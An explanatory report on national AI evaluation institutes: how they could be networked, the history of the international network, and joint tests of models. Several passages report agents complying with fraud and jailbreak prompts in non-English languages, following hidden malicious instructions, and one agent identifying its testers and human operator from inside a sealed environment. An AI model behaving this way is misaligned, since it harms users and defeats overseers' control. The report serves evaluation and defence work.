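# Centralized and federated networks of national AI evaluation institutes

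## What AI evaluation institutes share, and three ways to connect them

An AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Its staff check whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or giving expert advice on biological weapons. They also check whether people can get round the model's safeguards. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. Ten now cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members include the European Union, Singapore and Kenya.

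Companies offer the same models in all these countries. Ten institutes working alone would repeat much of each other's work and might reach different conclusions about the same model. They could instead let a central body do or direct the testing, work as equals under common rules, or have one institute act for the rest. The choice affects whether countries get consistent results, whether smaller institutes learn to test for themselves, and how easily dangerous material leaks.

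### One test from question to result

In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI was about to release. The institute wanted to learn whether a model could, on its own, find and use a way into a well-secured company network where nobody had deliberately left one (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

The institute's staff built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network that a model can attack without touching real machines. The work took five months, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on cyber defence, reviewed its design.

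OpenAI then supplied a pre-release version of the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, and the institute tested it from 10 to 13 November. Safeguards are the filters and trained refusals that stop ordinary users from getting help with an attack. With them on, a failed run could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that the safeguards had blocked the attempt.

GPT-6.2 Astra got into the network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The institute also tested two older OpenAI models on the same range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The institute compared the results with a threshold that OpenAI had defined for itself, and said that they supported the company's view that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. The AI Security Institute published *GPT-6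 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, and cautioned that the results do not describe a model whose safeguards are on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the simulated company also had no security team watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Anyone who repeats such a test must make many small choices that affect the score. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that get the best performance from a model. One such setting is the budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test of an Anthropic model on an easier range, The Last Ones, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The attack had 32 steps, which the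 institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its performance was still rising when the budget ran out, and the institute expected a larger budget to give a higher score.

### Why most institutes need the developer's consent

The Zero Energy test needed OpenAI to agree to hand over a model that was not yet on sale and turn off its safeguards. The institute could not have insisted on either. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Institutes like this usually lack such powers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes all lacked regulatory powers.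 The European Union's AI Office is the exception, because it enforces the EU's AI law.

Developers have reasons to agree to voluntary testing. Araujo and colleagues think government status helps an institute bargain, because companies that refuse voluntary tests may end up facing compulsory ones. Government testers can also draw on national-security expertise, an advantage the AI Security Institute stresses. And developers give up little control by agreeing; the trade association techUK (2024) told its members that the institute intends its tests as early warnings and that companies still decide whether to release their models.

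An institute without developers' consent can still test some models. It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and run it freely. It can also pay to use a closed model after release, with the safeguards on. Both options delay its findings. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a mid-2026 finding that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. An institute that can examine only open-weight models therefore learns about a dangerous cyber skill some months after it first appears.

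### Methods, results and access

Cooperating institutes have three things to give each other: methods, results and model access.

A method consists of a test's question, software, settings and scoring rules. Copying it takes almost no resources, and the institute that wrote it loses nothing. The UK institute published Inspect, its software for running tests, in April 2024, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes now use it. Some test material is shared less freely because it can help an attacker, such as a set of questions about pathogens or a working trick for getting past safeguards. Publishing test material can also spoil it, because a later model may train on the questions and score well from memory. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued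 for sharing as much as possible while withholding such material.

A result can be anything from a single sentence to a very long log. The sentence "it solved the range in 12 of 12 runs" gives an attacker little help, but the full log of those runs shows step by step how to break into a hardened company network. The log may also reveal information about the model that the developer considers a trade secret. Before the model is released, even the headline figure is useful to a competitor. Sharing a result cannot be undone, so whoever shares it has to decide beforehand how much of it the partner needs.

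Model access is permission to test a model, and it ranges from sending the model questions to examining its internal workings. The developer can withdraw this permission, and its home government can press it to do so. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days. An institute therefore cannot pass access to a partner as it would pass on software. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share model access, but they can do so only if the developers consent.

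### Three designs

In a hub-and-spoke design, a central body sets methods, holds results or controls access, and deals with each national institute. In a federated design, national institutes keep their own powers and data and cooperate under shared rules. In a lead-agency design, one national institute does a task for the others, which rely on its work.

| | Hub-and-spoke | Federated | Lead-agency |
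|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the method? | The central body | The institutes, by agreement | The lead institute |
| Who runs the test? | The central body, or national institutes on its instructions | Each institute for itself | The lead institute |
| Who holds the data? | The central body | Each institute holds its own and decides what to pass on | The lead institute; the others get a report |
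| Who may refuse? | The central body; a member can do little short of leaving | Any institute, at any step | The lead may turn down the task; the others may decline to rely on its result |

The developer and its home government can refuse access under all three arrangements. A secretariat, a standing office that organises a network's work, becomes a hub only when it gains a say over methods, data or access.

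*Modes of Network Governance*, by the organisation scholars Provan and Kenis, draws much the same distinctions for networks of health agencies, public bodies and firms. Its three forms are shared governance, in which members hold equal power, a lead organisation, and a separate administrative body that exists only to run the network, though a hub for AI testing would probably run tests as well. The paper also proposes conditions under which each form works. Shared governance suits groups of fewer than six to eight organisations whose members trust one another widely and agree on their aims. A lead organisation can work with less agreement and little trust between the other members. A separate body suits larger groups whose joint task requires skills the members lack.

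On size alone, the ten-member Network is too large for Provan and Kenis to expect cooperation among equals to run smoothly, though they add that widespread trust raises the limit. Their conditions are propositions derived from earlier research in fields where a leak rarely endangers the public. *Modes of network governance revisited*, a later review of the empirical literature, concluded that researchers have adopted the scheme as a vocabulary and built a research agenda on it. That is good evidence that the categories are useful, but weaker evidence that the predictions hold for AI testing.

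A network can use different designs for different parts of its work, so it may be federated in its methods but not in its access to models. The members of the Network agreed on their first guidance on good testing together, which is federated work. The UK institute maintains Inspect and other institutes use it, which is close to a lead-agency arrangement. A group of institutes could also agree on methods as equals and leave all biological tests to the one member with the right laboratory and security clearances.

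### Three criteria

Results are consistent when institutes that put the same question to the same model get answers that differ by no more than chance would explain. Checking this requires each institute's scores and a record of the model version, settings and scoring rules it used. The Network's guidance addresses comparability in both how evaluators generate a model's answers and how they analyse them. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Two institutes could therefore have tested nominally the same model a month apart and published scores that differed by a factor of two. With only ten attempts per version, a gap at least that wide would turn up by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons even if both versions were equally able. The newer version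 also solved a second range that no model had completed before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

Local capacity is what a smaller institute can do by itself that it could not do before it joined. The evidence for it is the tests the institute has designed or run, the staff who could run them again, and any access it holds in its own name. A country may receive every result a network produces and still have no capacity of its own. Institutes started with very different resources and plans. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the think tank CFG, lists over £100 million in initial investment for the UK institute, $10 million for the American one in 2024/25, and 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for Canada's. Araujo and colleagues noted that Japan's institute said at the outset that it would do no research and development, and planned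 to adopt tests devised by others. Building a test can be a bigger obstacle than running it. Almost any institute could afford to repeat Zero Energy at $168 a run, if someone gave it the range and the model, but few could spare five months of specialists' time to build it.

Leakage risk is the chance that sensitive test material, results or model access reach people who were not meant to have them, weighed by the harm that would follow. One can assess it by checking how many organisations hold each item, in how much detail, under what security, and with what record of incidents. Spreading copies across organisations gives thieves more targets, but keeping everything in one place means a single break-in exposes it all. The model being tested can also be a hazard. In an experiment that the UK's AI Security Institute described in April 2026, an AI agent inside a sealed test environment worked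 out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. In August the institute disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber test, and it paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published in October, reports that several of the institute's teams had tightened internet controls and added live monitoring, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. An institute with only a few staff would struggle to do the same.

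### One invented model under each design

Suppose a company in country A has built a closed model called Heron, and the governments of countries A, B and C want to know whether it can break into a hardened network unaided. Country A has a large institute, country B has the best cyber testers of the three, and country C has an institute of six people.

Under a hub-and-spoke design, a central body builds the range, and only its own staff know the layout. After checking with country A's government, the developer gives those staff access to a pre-release version of Heron with its safeguards off. Eight of their ten attempts succeed, and the full logs stay on the central body's machines. All three institutes receive the same short report, which gives the score, the settings and a general description of the attack method. There is only one score, so the countries cannot disagree about it, but a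 mistake in the setup would mislead all three. Country C's staff learn more about Heron than they could have found out alone, but they learn nothing new about testing. If country A's government had said no, nobody outside country A would have learned anything about Heron before its release.

Suppose instead that the three work as equals. They agree on the number of attempts, the token budget and the scoring rules, and each takes a copy of the range, so three teams know the layout. Each then asks for Heron separately. A and B get the pre-release version. The developer turns C down, so C waits for the release and tests the public version with its safeguards on. A records eight successes in ten attempts, B five and C none. C's result mostly measures the safeguards, which is useful information that neither A nor B collected. The gap between A and B may be luck, or A may have found better prompts.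 To find out, each would have to read the other's logs, but A's government regards A's logs as a security matter and refuses to share them. All three institutes now hold sensitive material, and the range is only as secure as the least protected of them. On the other hand, C's six staff have run a complete test and could run another.

In the lead-agency version, B runs the test. Its staff build the range, the developer opens Heron to them alone with the consent of country A's government, and the logs stay in B. A and C receive a report, and because they have agreed on mutual recognition, B's result counts for them without being repeated. There is again one score and one store of logs, but a government foreign to A and C now holds those logs, which amount to a detailed guide to breaking into hardened networks. A and C have to trust that B has not left out of the report anything its security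 services would prefer to keep to themselves. C can gain some skill only if B lets two of C's people join the team. If country A's government withdraws its consent halfway through, B's test stops, and C is left with no result and nobody who could start a test of its own.

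## How the international network of AI institutes works

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a forum where ten government bodies compare their methods for testing AI models and write shared guidance. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network has no authority over its members, so each chooses what to test and what to tell the others.

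### Origins

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to build an international network of AI institutes. Their leaders wrote in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government, that cooperation "may include" exchanging tests and data sets, sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and setting up common technical resources. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), called the statement the Network's founding document but noted that it defined no specific goals or mechanisms for working together.

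Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but have no seats of their own in the network. Kenya did not sign, but according to CSIS, the US secretaries of commerce and state announced in September 2024 that it would take the last seat. The Seoul statement contains no membership criteria that could have settled the choice. Germany and Italy still have an indirect voice through the European Union, whose AI Office represents all 27 member states. France has its own seat as well.

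Members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, in San Francisco in November 2024. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the Network as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They chose four areas of work: sharing research, developing common testing practices, looking for shared ways to interpret test results, and helping countries at all levels of development take part. They had already tried out one joint test of a model.

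The American institute became the Network's first chair. According to a fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the US standards agency, the members were to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet in San Francisco. The fact sheet also announced more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on synthetic content, which is AI-generated text, images and sound. This money was not a budget for the Network. Australia planned to spend its share through its national science agency, and South Korea through its own institute's programme.

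### From safety to measurement

The members met again in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. They gave the Network its present name and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that a draft document called it a "re-focus".

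By then the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

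The first joint text under the new name was the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026. Its eight points of agreement are all about how to run and report tests. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they design a test. They should describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, read through transcripts to catch errors, and give estimates of uncertainty. They should also choose settings that fit the purpose, since testing the best a model can do requires different settings from testing ordinary use, and check how models and their safeguards perform in different languages and cultures.

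The members also listed five open questions, including whether a test should start from a risk model, a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some people at the San Diego meeting noted that some evaluations, such as tests on public benchmarks, do not measure risk. In the 2024 mission statement, by contrast, the institutes had described themselves as helping governments understand risks and reduce harm. The new name therefore came with a narrower common task, which is easier to agree on when governments disagree about how dangerous AI is.

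Another open question was what information evaluators should share. This question matters more for the Network's design, because a member can follow all eight points of agreement without sharing anything with another member.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance document on good testing practice. Individual institutes had already been working on the open questions. The AI Security Institute reported that Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the software and tools around a model. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether a deeper study is worthwhile. Canada's institute wrote about disclosure. The members plan to work next on AI agents, which are models that carry out long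 tasks by themselves.

### What the founding texts leave out

In the Seoul statement and the mission statement, governments and institutes say what they "intend" and "plan" to do. Neither text sets up an organisation that could hold money, employ people or sign a contract with a developer.

Neither text contains a voting rule or a procedure for admitting or expelling members. The members work by agreement, and one that dislikes a proposal can decline to take part. An eleventh government that wanted to join would have no criteria to meet and no office to apply to. The members may have settled some of this privately in San Francisco, but their public statements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 do not mention voting rules, admission criteria, a common budget or permanent staff.

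The texts also do not require members to share their findings. The members planned to share the results of domestic tests only "as appropriate", and each judges what is appropriate. If the British institute found a serious weakness in a model that Kenyan banks were about to adopt, the mission statement would allow it to warn Kenya's government the same day, wait until the developer had fixed the problem, or keep the finding to itself.

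Some members have since made further commitments outside the Network. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), nine governments and nine companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. They also recognised the Network's role in making methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions. Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed on 9 November 2026. The other six members, including the United States, are not signatories. The declaration does not define "non-sensitive", so each government can still decide what to withhold.

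### What the coordinator does

As coordinator, the UK prepares common texts. In February 2026 its AI Security Institute said it would lead the work of turning members' discussions into more detailed guidance that year. It has also published the Network's statements on its website. The institute described the coordinator role as one it held "in 2026", so another member may take over in 2027.

This makes the UK a convenor, a member that brings the others together and prepares their joint work without authority over them. It cannot tell Japan's institute which settings to use, demand Canada's logs, or stop CAISI from publishing a result, so it is not a hub. It is also not a lead agency for the whole Network, because the members have not agreed to rely on British test results in place of their own. Before the San Francisco meeting, both the article *Safer together* on the OECD's AI policy site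 and IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* had called for a secretariat. The members instead gave coordination to an institute that also runs its own tests.

The UK has a great deal of influence, but most of it comes from resources that it would have even if it were not coordinator. Its institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025 to 2026 annual report of DSIT, the British science department. Other institutes would probably keep using its testing software, Inspect, if France or Singapore became coordinator. Neither the software nor the role gives the UK control over which models it can test, as the 17-day loss of access to new American models in September 2026 showed.

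Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the British institute could act as an honest broker on technical questions because it has expertise and belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. Their case is stronger for questions of method, where members can judge a proposal on its merits, than for model access, which American companies and the US government control.

The AI Security Institute's place within the British government is also changing. In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported a minister's statement that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In October the institute's website still described it as a directorate of the science department. Moving closer to the prime minister could give the institute more influence with companies and foreign governments, but it might also tie its work as the network's coordinator more closely to British policy.

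### Unequal members

The members have equal standing but very different resources. In the table, the sums for the UK, the United States and Canada are early allocations to institutes, while those for Australia and South Korea cover only research on synthetic content.

| Member | Resources and powers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Over £100 million in initial investment; no power to compel companies to share models | CFG, 2024; Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026 |
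| United States | $10 million for 2024/25; develops guidelines and helps industry write voluntary standards | CFG, 2024; NIST, 2026 |
| European Union | AI Office draws up codes of practice for developers of the most powerful models under the EU's AI law | CSIS, 2024 |
| Canada | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years | CFG, 2024 |
| Japan | No regulatory powers; planned at the outset to do no research and development | Araujo and colleagues, 2024 |
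| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years | NIST, 2024 |
| Australia | 2.2 million Australian dollars a year | NIST, 2024 |
| France | Evaluation programme begun by two public research bodies; now has a national institute, INESIA | CSIS, 2024; AI Security Institute, 2026 |
| Singapore | Helped the British and American institutes lead the first joint test | NIST, 2024 |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute | *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, 2025 |

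These figures do not support a ranking. They cover different periods and purposes, and most date from 2024, when several institutes were new.

The difference in legal powers is just as important. The EU's AI Office and institutes without its powers can share a method, but they will use the results differently. The AI Office may need a finding it can defend in an enforcement case, while an institute that relies on a developer's goodwill for access may prefer to tell the developer privately.

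The Network's mission statement refers to "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", so a government could join without having an institute. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) describes Kenya as the only African member and says the other nine members have dedicated institutes. To remedy this, it proposes an African institute that would do research and testing for the continent and represent African priorities abroad. Through the Network, Kenya can comment on draft guidance and receive tools that others have built, but it gets no money to hire testers and no right to demand anything from developers.

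### The American position

The United States once chaired the Network and is now a member with openly national aims. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" and for high standards of measurement. These aims follow from the task that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025, which was to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards.

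National interest was part of the American case for the Network from the start, and the main change since then is that the government says so more plainly. In 2024 the think tank CSIS argued that the United States should keep leading the Network because the resulting practices would mostly affect American companies. CSIS also argued that membership alongside the EU's AI Office would let American officials influence the rules the office was then writing.

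*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), a critique of AI governance, argues that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and that the Network's coordinating role is now "increasingly nominal". But the United States appears to have stayed involved in the Network's work on testing methods. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST says the consensus reached there reflects much of CAISI's work, including its draft guide to automated testing. The guidance completed in July builds on a NIST publication, and the United States was still on the list of members that month. The United States may still have withdrawn from joint tests, since NIST's account covers only discussions and guidance.

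CAISI's choices matter more than any other member's because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in the United States. The other members could carry on with a joint project much as before if Kenya stayed away. The Network gives no member a veto, but a project that needed unreleased American models would probably fail if the United States objected.

### Countries outside

China is the most important country outside the network. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted its absence in 2024 because China had attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park a year before. China has since founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 participating countries, according to The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026). That organisation deals with AI governance in general, so it competes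 with the network for diplomatic attention more than it serves as a second network of testers.

India belongs to neither the Network nor the Chinese organisation. The Network's members arranged to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but India was not listed as a member in July. The Week's opinion article warned that staying out of the Chinese organisation could leave India isolated. Another opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), argued in October that if India waits, others will define what AI safety means for the developing world.

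Members can test Chinese models even though China is not in the Network, because many of the best are open-weight. The AI Security Institute's mid-2026 study of open-weight models' cyber skills included two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. But the institutes can start such tests only after release, when nobody can recall the weights. The Network has no Chinese member they could ask for earlier access or warn about dangerous findings.

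## Joint tests of the same models by several institutes

Between November 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network held three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes tested the same models and compared their methods and results. They wanted to learn how to test, so they used mostly open-weight models and public test questions. Those models are now old, and their scores are no guide to what current models can do, but the scores are still useful evidence of how much competent institutes' results can differ when they test the same model, and why.

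| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead members | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Singapore for leaks and fraud, UK for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two in each part, all unnamed |
| Material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
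| Members that ran models | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Australia and Japan for one language each | Singapore, France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia |
| Grading | Software | A language model and people | A language model and people for leaks and fraud; software for hacking |

### Three scores for one model

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the GSM8K benchmark, a fixed set of school mathematics problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason in writing before it answered, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported scores of 96.4% for the United States, 94.8% for the UK and 89.9% for Singapore, a spread of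 6.5 percentage points.

The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the spread in scores to parsing, the step in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text, and to the limit on how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. A model can solve a problem and still score zero if the software looks for the answer in the wrong place or the text stops before the answer. After the teams aligned their code, Singapore's score for the same model rose to 96.2%.

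On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team refined detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering. The model scored 82.7 on F1, which rewards including the right words and leaving out wrong ones. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with the UK's basic instructions and no examples. All three scores are valid, but the American score is closer to the best the model could do, while the British score is closer to how it performs when someone simply asks a question. A government that saw only the scores might think the institutes disagreed about the model.

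### How large a gap has to be

After the teams aligned their code, the British and American mathematics scores still differed by 1.6 points. Whether a gap like that needs explaining depends on how much scores vary by chance. An invented example with a larger gap shows how to work this out.

Suppose institute A finds that a model answers 72% of 500 questions correctly, and institute B finds 66%. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between that score and the one an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. If the model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For A this is √(0.72 × 0.28/500), or 2.0 points, and for B it is √(0.66 × 0.34/500), or 2.1 points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.0² + 2.1²), or 2.9 points. The 6-point gap is about two standard errors, and chance alone would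 produce a gap at least that wide about once in 25 comparisons.

Institutes that run the same benchmark ask the same 500 questions, so their samples are not independent. A question that is hard in institute A's run is usually hard in institute B's. A paired analysis accounts for this by comparing the runs question by question. Let n be the number of questions, b the number the model answered correctly only in A's run, and c the number it answered correctly only in B's. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

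If b is 45 and c is 15, A still leads by 30 questions, or 6 points, but the standard error falls to 1.5 points. The gap is about four standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. If b is 115 and c is 85, A leads by the same 6 points, but the standard error is 2.8 points and pairing has made little difference. Neither institute can tell from the headline scores which case applies. Each needs the other's result on every question, and many institutes don't publish results in that much detail.

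Even a paired analysis cannot show whether a gap comes from the model or from the settings. Suppose B had set a token limit that cut off the model's longest answers. With 5,000 questions instead of 500, the standard error for independent samples would shrink from 2.9 points to 0.9, but the gap would stay near 6 points because the limit would spoil about the same share of answers. The institutes would be more certain that their scores differed, but they still wouldn't know why. B could find the cause by rerunning the test with A's limit.

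In the pilot, the British and American teams reported margins of error of 0.6 and 0.5 points. If these are standard errors, as their size suggests, the remaining gap of 1.6 points was also about two standard errors. The gap may have been due to chance or to a further difference in settings.

### What members knew about their own languages

The pilot included one test in fourteen languages, which only the American institute ran. The worked examples given to the model were in English, even when the question was in another language. The model did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but the English examples may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

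In a later joint exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested two models in ten languages. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports the early findings, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions). Singapore's institute ran the models in all ten languages, and speakers of each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. Answers in other languages were usually somewhat less safe than those in English, by up to 10 to 15 points. The models were weakest against jailbreaking.

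South Korea's team looked at 127 jailbreaking prompts to which a model had responded differently in Korean and English. In 98 cases the attack worked only in Korean, so a test in English alone would have missed the failure. In the other 29 it worked only in English.

Kenya's team found Kiswahili answers in which a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points on some kinds of harm, so a Kenyan regulator could not have assumed that a finding about one applied to the other.

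Other teams found faults in the questions themselves. The Malay translation rendered "forge", as in forging someone's handwriting, as a neutral word for copying, which made a harmful request look innocent. Canada's Cantonese speaker pointed out that one prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poems. That copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so an answer that would count as a failure in another country was lawful there.

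*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent exercise, for which Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. In one, the AI agent has to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company, and use a fake link to get a customer to change the PIN for M-Pesa, its mobile payment service. Canada's team translated the task into Telugu, a language of southern India. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu, a failure that neither team would have found alone.

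A central body could hire speakers of all these languages, and might translate more consistently than teams from seven members did. It would find it harder to hire people who also know which frauds are common in Nairobi or when a copyright expires in Canada. But the local teams were small. In the language exercise, one person judged all the Farsi answers and another judged all the Telugu ones. South Korea had four reviewers, who often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading.

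Korea's team also published the counts needed for a paired analysis. It compared 239 cases from the agent exercise in English and Korean. The agents behaved acceptably in both languages in 62 cases, only in English in 50, only in Korean in 9, and in neither in 118. English led by 41 cases, or 17 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is 3.0 points with pairing and 4.4 without it. The lead is too large to attribute to chance under either analysis, but if it had been smaller, the choice of analysis could have changed the conclusion.

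### Automated graders against people

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so institutes often have another language model grade them. In the language exercise, this automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean.

The direction of the grader's errors matters more than their number. On one set of prompts, Japan's team compared the grader's verdicts with its own on 800 answers from the two models. People found 111 answers unacceptable. The grader flagged 52 of these and passed the other 59, and it never flagged an answer that people had accepted. An institute that relied on the grader would have reported that 6.5% of answers were unacceptable, instead of 13.9%. The most common mistake across the exercise was to accept an answer that opened with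 a warning but still gave the harmful information.

Grading an agent is harder than grading a single answer because the grader has to follow a series of actions. In the agent exercise, average disagreement with people was about 23% for one automated grader and 28% for the other, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. One task told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the automated graders classed it as harmless. The graders were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so an institute cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

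Human verdicts vary too. The chapters by Canada, South Korea and France give the larger agent's English pass rate as 57.1%, 59.5% and 60%, even though Singapore ran the English tasks only once. The teams may have differed in how they treated runs that nobody could assess. In an earlier exercise, Japan's reviewers could see the automated verdict before giving their own, which may have swayed them. Singapore therefore kept the automated verdicts off the main grading sheet in the agent exercise.

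A pass could also mean different things. Agents passed some tasks by refusing a harmful request and others by completing a harmless one. In some tasks, a harmless request led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent passed if it did not follow that instruction. Canada's team found that the smaller agent passed more of the tasks with harmless requests in Farsi than in English. The team concluded that the agent passed more often because it was less able to carry out the hidden instructions in Farsi, not because it was safer, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. France's team argued that evaluators should report a separate pass rate for each kind of task.

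### Which settings mattered for hacking tasks

The cybersecurity part of the agent exercise tested settings more systematically. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the AI Office as one of three members that ran these tests. The others were the UK and Australia. The three members tested two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string of text by breaking into a system or decoding a file. All three began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then changed one setting at a time.

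The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. With the starting settings, model E solved about two-thirds of the tasks in the easier benchmark and about a tenth in the harder one. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, lowered model E's success rate but not model F's. The key findings at the end and the British summary both swap the two models by mistake. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no clear effect.

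Doubling the token budget to 5 million brought almost no extra successes, but this has not held for newer models. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model was still improving at 100 million tokens. Institutes therefore have to recheck which settings matter with each generation of models.

On 45 of the 79 easier tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its ability. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Singapore's part of the exercise reported only one run per model and language, which is another reason to treat its smaller differences with caution.

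Flaws in the test caused some failures. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed downloads, in 40% of model F's failed attempts and 13% of model E's. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. The members found this error by reading transcripts. Three institutes using the same faulty task would all have recorded the same low score, and their agreement would have made it look reliable.

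### Who did the work, and who learned from it

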